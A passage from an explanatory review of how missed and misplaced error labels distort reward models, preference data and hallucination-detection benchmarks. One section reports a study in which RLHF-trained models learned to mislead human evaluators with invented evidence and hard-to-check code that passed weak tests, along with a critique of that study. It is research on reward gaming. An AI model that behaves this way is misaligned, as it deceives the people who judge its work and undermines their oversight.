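One remedy is to reward only answers in which the checker finds no inconsistency, so that filler can't compensate for a false claim. *Only Say What You Know* used this method as a baseline. Another remedy is to decide in advance what a good answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores answers against a checklist of relevant facts, so irrelevant claims don't count toward the checklist score, and uses a separate reward model to assess whether the claims are true. The method also avoids searching the web during training, when the algorithm has to score many answers. *Learning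 to Reason for Factuality* describes existing search-based checkers as too slow for this.

The claim-share formula turns checks of individual claims into a single score for the whole answer. The checker may identify the claim about carbon dioxide as false, but the learning algorithm has to infer this by comparing many answers and their scores. In principle, a developer could attach each verdict to the sentence containing the claim and use Wu and colleagues' formula.

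### Dense rewards without any marks

Some methods try to locate errors using only preferences between whole answers. A standard reward model produces a score at every token, but training uses only the last one, and the earlier scores are mostly noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains the model so that each score predicts the final one from the text so far. One added training term penalises the distance between each intermediate score and the final score, and another penalises jumps in score between neighbouring tokens. The change in score from one token to the next then estimates how much that token helped or hurt the answer.

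In one example, a model lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 where it should write 8. The score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers over the later, correct numbers. Nikulkov also tested how often the reward model could identify the preferred answer given only the first half of each. Accuracy rose from 51% to 85% for a version based on Llama 3.1 8B and from 60% to 89% for the largest model.

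This didn't produce a better language model. An LLM judge preferred its answers in 33.7% of comparisons and those of an ordinarily trained model in 34.3%. The experiment wasn't really a test of dense rewards, because the language model still received its reward at the end and the intermediate scores only helped the algorithm predict that reward. The method did reduce peak memory by up to 27% and time per training step by up to 19%.

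Labels on individual steps still seem to work better for finding mistakes. Nikulkov's method reached an average F1 of 44.9% on a test of locating errors in mathematical solutions, compared with 78.3% for a model trained on step labels. That model was nine times larger, so the labels don't explain the whole gap.

More fundamentally, the method can only redistribute judgments people have already made. If raters prefer a false answer because it sounds confident and never notice the error, the intermediate scores will credit the confident wording.

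### When finer feedback does worse

More detailed feedback can also lead to a worse reward model. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared coarse and fine feedback on about 5,000 AI-generated images. Nine people rated their satisfaction with each image. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 separate qualities, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the nouns in the prompt, and then combined those predictions into an overall score.

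The coarse model predicted people's ratings better than the detailed model did. It was also cheaper for a given level of accuracy, assuming that each extra quality costs as much to label as the overall rating. The difference mattered less when the reward models selected new images. People preferred the coarse model's choice 25.6% of the time and the detailed model's choice 24.9%, and were unsure about the rest.

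This result doesn't carry over directly to marked errors. The detailed scores came from AI models, not people, and they described qualities of the whole image rather than where its faults were. The AI scores may have been poor substitutes for human judgments.

A second experiment suggests another explanation. The researchers invented a rule for judging images good or bad by three known qualities. A reward model trained on those three qualities did better than one trained only on the final verdict, but when the researchers trained it on other qualities instead, its accuracy fell sharply. Wu and colleagues had an advantage because they told workers what made a good answer and trained reward models on those same criteria.

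## What do missed and misplaced errors do to preference data and benchmarks?

When an annotator compares two answers, a missed error can change which one they prefer. In a hypothetical pair, answer A contains one false statement and answer B contains three. The annotator has a 0.2 chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, and never mistakes a true statement for a false one. They choose the answer in which they notice fewer errors, and go by style if the numbers are equal.

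The chance of noticing none of B's errors is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. Going through every combination gives the figures below, with a more thorough annotator for comparison:

| What the annotator sees | Chance of noticing each error: 0.2 | Chance of noticing each error: 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| More errors in B | 41% | 84% |
| More errors in A | 10% | 2% |
| The same number in both | 49% | 14% |

At 0.2, this annotator chooses about half the labels based on style, even though they never let style outweigh an error they have seen. In most of those cases, they have noticed no errors in either answer.

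If annotators have a 0.2 chance of noticing each error, and style favours A and B equally often, A gets 65% of the labels. At 0.7, A gets 91%. But if B is the more confident answer and annotators like confidence, B wins every tie. B then gets 59% of the labels at 0.2, so a reward model trained on them would learn to prefer the answer with three times as many errors. At 0.7, B would get only 16%. Hosking and colleagues' experiment suggested that confidence may also make errors harder to notice. If B's confidence halved the chance of noticing each of its errors from 0.2 to 0.1, B would get 78% of the labels.

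Taking a majority vote makes this worse. If each annotator independently chooses B 59% of the time, a majority vote of three annotators chooses it 63% of the time, and a vote of five chooses it 66% of the time.

Real errors vary in how serious and how noticeable they are, and real annotators don't follow such a strict rule. The example also ignores where annotators think each error lies, because location doesn't affect a comparison. Someone who marks "third most" instead of "carbon dioxide" still counts one error in the gas answer. Misplaced marks distort benchmarks that score exact words.

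### A similar test with real annotators

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, created answer pairs much like the invented one. They had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 factual questions, such as what inspired the design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Most answers were about five sentences long. They then changed one to three facts, such as names, dates or numbers, in one answer of each pair and corrected any obvious errors in the other. Both answers came from the same model, so style gave few clues about which was more accurate.

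Three people compared every pair. On average, they called 18% of the pairs ties and chose the more accurate answer in 77% of the rest, so they were right on 63% of all pairs and wrong on 19%.

Some of the right choices were probably lucky guesses. If annotators who noticed no error either called a tie or guessed, they would have guessed right about as often as wrong, and they chose wrongly in 19% of pairs. Subtracting the lucky guesses leaves 44% of pairs in which annotators noticed an error. With two errors in each altered answer, this implies a 25% chance of noticing each one. The estimate is rough, because people may also choose wrongly after mistaking a true statement for a false one, but it is close to the recall of about 20% in Cecil and Freedman's study.

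Developers also use language models to label preferences, and these models can miss the same kinds of error. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose the more accurate answer 63% of the time when the prompt simply asked for the better text. This rose to 78% with a longer prompt that told it, among other things, to write its own answer for comparison. When GPT-4o also had a tool that checked claims by web search, it reached 81% with the simple prompt and 80% with the longer one, so the tool added little to the longer prompt.

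Findeis and colleagues paired correct solutions to 310 competition programming problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. AI judges without tools preferred the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The correct solutions came from an existing dataset and looked slightly different from GPT-4's, and the researchers suspect that models favour text resembling their own. When a judge based on GPT-3.5 could run the code, its accuracy rose from 31% to 71%.

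### Instructions to annotators

Some preference datasets let annotators decide how much accuracy matters. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how chatbots use what they remember about a user, participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, and the instructions emphasised overall preference.

Other projects have stricter rules. The guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) list invented quotations, references, scientific studies and statistics as critical errors that typically outweigh an answer's good qualities. If both answers contain critical errors, annotators should label the pair "Both Fail" instead of choosing the better one.

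That option keeps a bad answer from being rewarded just because the other was also bad. But a rule about how to weigh errors only helps with errors that annotators notice. The annotator in the worked example already follows a stricter rule and still decides by style half the time. Invented references are hard to notice because they look much like real ones until somebody searches for them.

Annotators are more likely to notice a wrong answer if they can see the right one. In an audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators saw a reference answer beside each pair of model answers. They judged correctness first and considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. This should work well for questions with a short answer, but a reference answer for a long biography would have to cover every fact the model might get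 wrong.

### Audits of preference labels

Researchers can check whether labels are stable without knowing which answers are accurate. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. In some of the other comparisons, they may have changed to "about the same" rather than preferring the opposite answer. People were less consistent about answers they had called only slightly better, so the researchers tested models only on pairs where someone had called one answer much better.

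Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. When they removed the annotators who gave the most inconsistent responses, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers argue that many responses are not settled preferences, because people form opinions on the spot or interpret the same question differently.

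Both audits concern matters of taste or values, where people may be less consistent than they are about facts. A repeat test also would not reveal an annotator who overlooked the same false statement both times.

### Training a model to convince people

If people reward answers that merely look correct, training could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two kinds of task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

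In the reading task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. The researchers trained one version of Llama 2 7B with a reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

In the programming task, the researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B to write programs. Its reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated human evaluators, who in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

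People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 evaluators in the reading task could consult the story and had three minutes per question. The ten students in the programming task had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved the output | People's error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training |
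|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. In the reading task with the task-specific reward, people became worse than chance at judging whether the model had chosen the right answer.

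The evaluators kept up their effort after the models were trained, using the full three minutes on the reading questions as before and spending slightly longer on the programs. But the trained reading model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, such as statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

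When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much the experiment shows about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the story at all. Because the model couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, a persuasive argument was the main thing left to reward. When they reran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about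 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, the full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a prompt that asked for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. Restoring the stories explained only part of the difference. When they removed the stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

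Their replication covers only one of the three settings and doesn't repeat the human evaluation. They found a milder version of the truncation problem in the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if the truncation explained most of the programming result.

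That version also includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that truncation is common in RLHF software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They add that they hid the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. The critics object that the original paper mentioned neither choice.

The reply about time doesn't justify hiding the story from the model being trained, though it has some merit for factual answers since many annotators can't check most of the claims they rate. The corrected experiment suggests that a model gains more from being right than from being persuasive if it can find the right answer and its reward model can recognise it. The risk is greatest when the model is likely to be wrong and annotators can't tell. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an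 incentive to mislead, and add that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

### What SHAM-Bench found

When error detectors are scored against human marks, both missed and misplaced errors affect the scores. SHAM-Bench, a collection of six datasets that Huang and Lane released in October 2026, covers summaries, translations, biographies, texts written from structured data, and questions answered with and without a supplied source.

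The share of words that people marked ranges across the datasets from 3% in the summaries in RAGTruth, the largest dataset, to 47% in a set of summaries by older models. Part of this difference reflects how often the models made mistakes, but the annotators also followed different rules, some favouring short spans and others allowing long ones.

Huang and Lane tested seven detectors, five of which can mark spans:

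| Detector | Span F1, average of six tasks | Span F1, RAGTruth question answering | Span F1, FaithBench summaries | Sentence F1, average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B trained on RAGTruth | 0.518 | 0.865 | 0.323 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5-mini with reasoning | 0.498 | 0.603 | 0.387 | 0.691 |
| LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | 0.482 | 0.833 | 0.307 | 0.638 |
| FAVA, trained on artificial errors | 0.381 | 0.695 | 0.310 | 0.540 |
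| PsiloQA, trained on labels from GPT-4o | 0.239 | 0.072 | 0.225 | 0.484 |

The best average for spans is only 0.518, from a detector that does very well on data from the project that produced its training labels and much worse on other data. GPT-5-mini, which was not trained on any of these datasets, performed more evenly.

GPT-5-mini ranks first when scoring is by sentence instead of by word. On the English answers from Mu-SHROOM, its F1 rises from 0.642 for spans to 0.944 for sentences. Much of that rise comes easily, because nearly every sentence in those answers contains a marked error. Even PsiloQA, which marks something in almost every answer, scores 0.898. On FAVABench, a set of longer answers to open questions, GPT-5-mini reaches only 0.450 even for sentences, so it disagrees with the annotators there about more than where errors start and end.

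Huang and Lane also examined GPT-5-mini's mistakes. GPT-5-mini marked at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 spans that people had marked (74.9%), but its boundaries were often far from theirs. Its spans averaged 23 words longer than the human ones when it marked too much and 31 words shorter when it marked too little.

That left 2,524 human spans that GPT-5-mini missed entirely. Huang and Lane asked GPT-5.4 to classify them:

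| GPT-5.4's explanation | Share of the missed spans |
|---|---|
| The human label was wrong or questionable | 64% |
| The answer overgeneralised from the source | 14% |
| The answer added an unsupported detail | 11% |
| The answer attributed information to the wrong source or person | 7% |
| The answer used unsupported subjective language, such as "cozy" | 3% |

The 64% are mostly spans that people marked even though the source supported the text or the wording was an acceptable paraphrase, along with some stray fragments and duplicate marks. GPT-5-mini at least partly recovered 75% of all human spans. If GPT-5.4 was right about every span in the 64%, removing them would raise that share to 89%.

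GPT-5.4 may well have gotten many classifications wrong. Nobody checked them, and Huang and Lane describe them as approximate. Valjakka and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's labels can change greatly with the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini also come from the same company and may overlook the same errors. If a person marked an error that both models overlooked, GPT-5.4 would wrongly classify the human label as the mistake.

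This analysis also can't show how many errors people missed. Those errors would be among the passages that only GPT-5-mini marked, which Huang and Lane didn't classify.

### Correct detections that count as false alarms

If annotators miss an error and a detector finds it, the benchmark records a false alarm. Suppose a set of answers contains 100 errors, but the answer key lists only 20 of them and nothing else. The table shows how four invented detectors would score, assuming the last two are equally likely to find listed and unlisted errors.

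| Detector | True precision | True recall | True F1 | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 20% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Copies the annotators | 100% | 20% | 0.33 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Cautious | 90% | 50% | 0.64 | 18% | 50% | 0.26 |
| Thorough | 60% | 80% | 0.69 | 12% | 80% | 0.21 |

When a benchmark uses annotators' marks as its answer key, a detector that copies the annotators gets a higscore than one that finds every real error. If the key contains a share c of the real errors, the perfect detector's F1 score can be at most 2c / (1 + c), which is 0.67 if annotators found half the errors and 0.89 if they found 80%. A detector can score higher only by leaving out errors that the annotators also missed, so a developer who optimizes for the benchmark may be training a detector to miss those errors.

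The penalty is especially large in SHAM-Bench for answers in which people marked nothing. The benchmark averages F1 scores over answers, and the reported results imply that an unmarked answer scores 1 if the detector also marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. Finding one real error that the annotators missed can therefore reduce an answer's score from 1 to 0.

In Cecil and Freedman's study, this kind of distortion made GPT-5's precision appear to be 2% before adjudication. They conclude that datasets with one annotator per answer are probably incomplete.

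RAGTruth, which supplies 41% of SHAM-Bench's examples, probably has unmarked errors too. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's labels with a refined version, RAGTruth-Enhance, which adds 3,540 marked spans, including at least one in each of 676 answers that originally had none. The most common additions (39%) are generalisations that go beyond the source, such as calling a country a "common route" to somewhere else. Another 25% are numerical or logical inconsistencies. The numerical cases should be fairly easy to settle, but people could reasonably disagree about some of the generalisations, so some of the added marks may not be errors that the original annotators missed.

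When a detector and the labels disagree, either could be wrong. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that three AI judges flagged hallucinations in most of 176 answers that RAGTruth records as clean. Qwen flagged 74.4%, Llama 78.4% and Gemma 97.7%. A judge that flags nearly everything is probably too strict, but the researchers say their data can't show whether the annotators missed unsupported content or the judges objected to sound answers. The answer matters in practice because their software edited 83.5% of these answers.

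Using more than one annotator reduces these errors but doesn't remove them. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators judged whether a long source text supported each sentence. After two rounds of training and feedback, individual annotators were about 77% accurate, and labels that two annotators agreed on were 89% accurate.

Automatic labels can have similar gaps. Many benchmarks label an answer correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer, as measured by a score called ROUGE-L. Valjakka and colleagues chose the cut-off that best matched human labels and then applied it to other answers from the same model. Across all 900 answers, the cut-off missed 195 of the 401 that the human annotator considered hallucinated. If a detector flagged those 195 answers, they would be counted as false alarms.

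### When rankings survive bad labels

A benchmark with faulty labels could still rank detectors correctly. Huang and Lane argue, without testing it, that differences in annotation style and quality are unlikely to change the ranking in SHAM-Bench, because the benchmark combines many datasets.

The invented detectors suggest when the ranking would hold. If the missing labels are unrelated to which errors each detector finds, an incomplete answer key leaves measured recall about the same and reduces every detector's precision by the same factor. A detector with both higher precision and higher recall therefore stays ahead. But the thorough detector in the table has higher recall and lower precision than the cautious one, and it falls from first to second because incomplete labels reduce precision and F1 gives more weight to whichever figure is lower.

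Combining datasets helps only if their faults differ. If the annotators of all the datasets tend to miss plausible, confidently worded errors, a detector that specialises in those errors will look worse on every dataset.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested how correcting the labels affects a ranking. They collected 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks. Each claim came with a document and a label for whether the document supports it. Four language models checked the claims, and the researchers then reviewed 344 cases in which a model had disagreed with the label and three AI judges had approved the model's reasoning. In 117 cases the label was wrong (6.7% of all claims), 159 cases were ambiguous (9.1%), and in the other 68 the model was wrong.

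Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims left five of the nine ranked models in the same place, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the top and Llama 3.1 8B at the bottom. MiniCheck, a small model built for checking claims, fell from second to fifth, and the three models below it each moved up one place. Only 3.7 points had separated second place from fifth before these changes. MiniCheck had done best on the ambiguous claims, scoring 30.9 against the original labels while OpenAI's o1 scored 9.4, so part of its earlier lead came from claims with no clear right answer.

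The corrections may have favoured some models. Seo and colleagues reviewed a label only if at least one language model had disagreed with it, so any correction moved the label towards a model's verdict. All nine scores rose by about 8 to 13 points. The ranking excluded the four models that had flagged the claims, but similar models could still have benefited. Wrong labels that no model had disagreed with stayed in the benchmark.

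Large gaps between detectors are therefore more reliable than small ones. PsiloQA's span score on SHAM-Bench is less than half of GPT-5-mini's, and modest changes to the labels probably wouldn't reverse their order. The gap of 0.02 between GPT-5-mini and the detector trained on RAGTruth is much less reliable. Labels from the RAGTruth project also make up 41% of the test, so that detector may have learned to miss the same kinds of error as the annotators, while GPT-5-mini would lose points for finding them.
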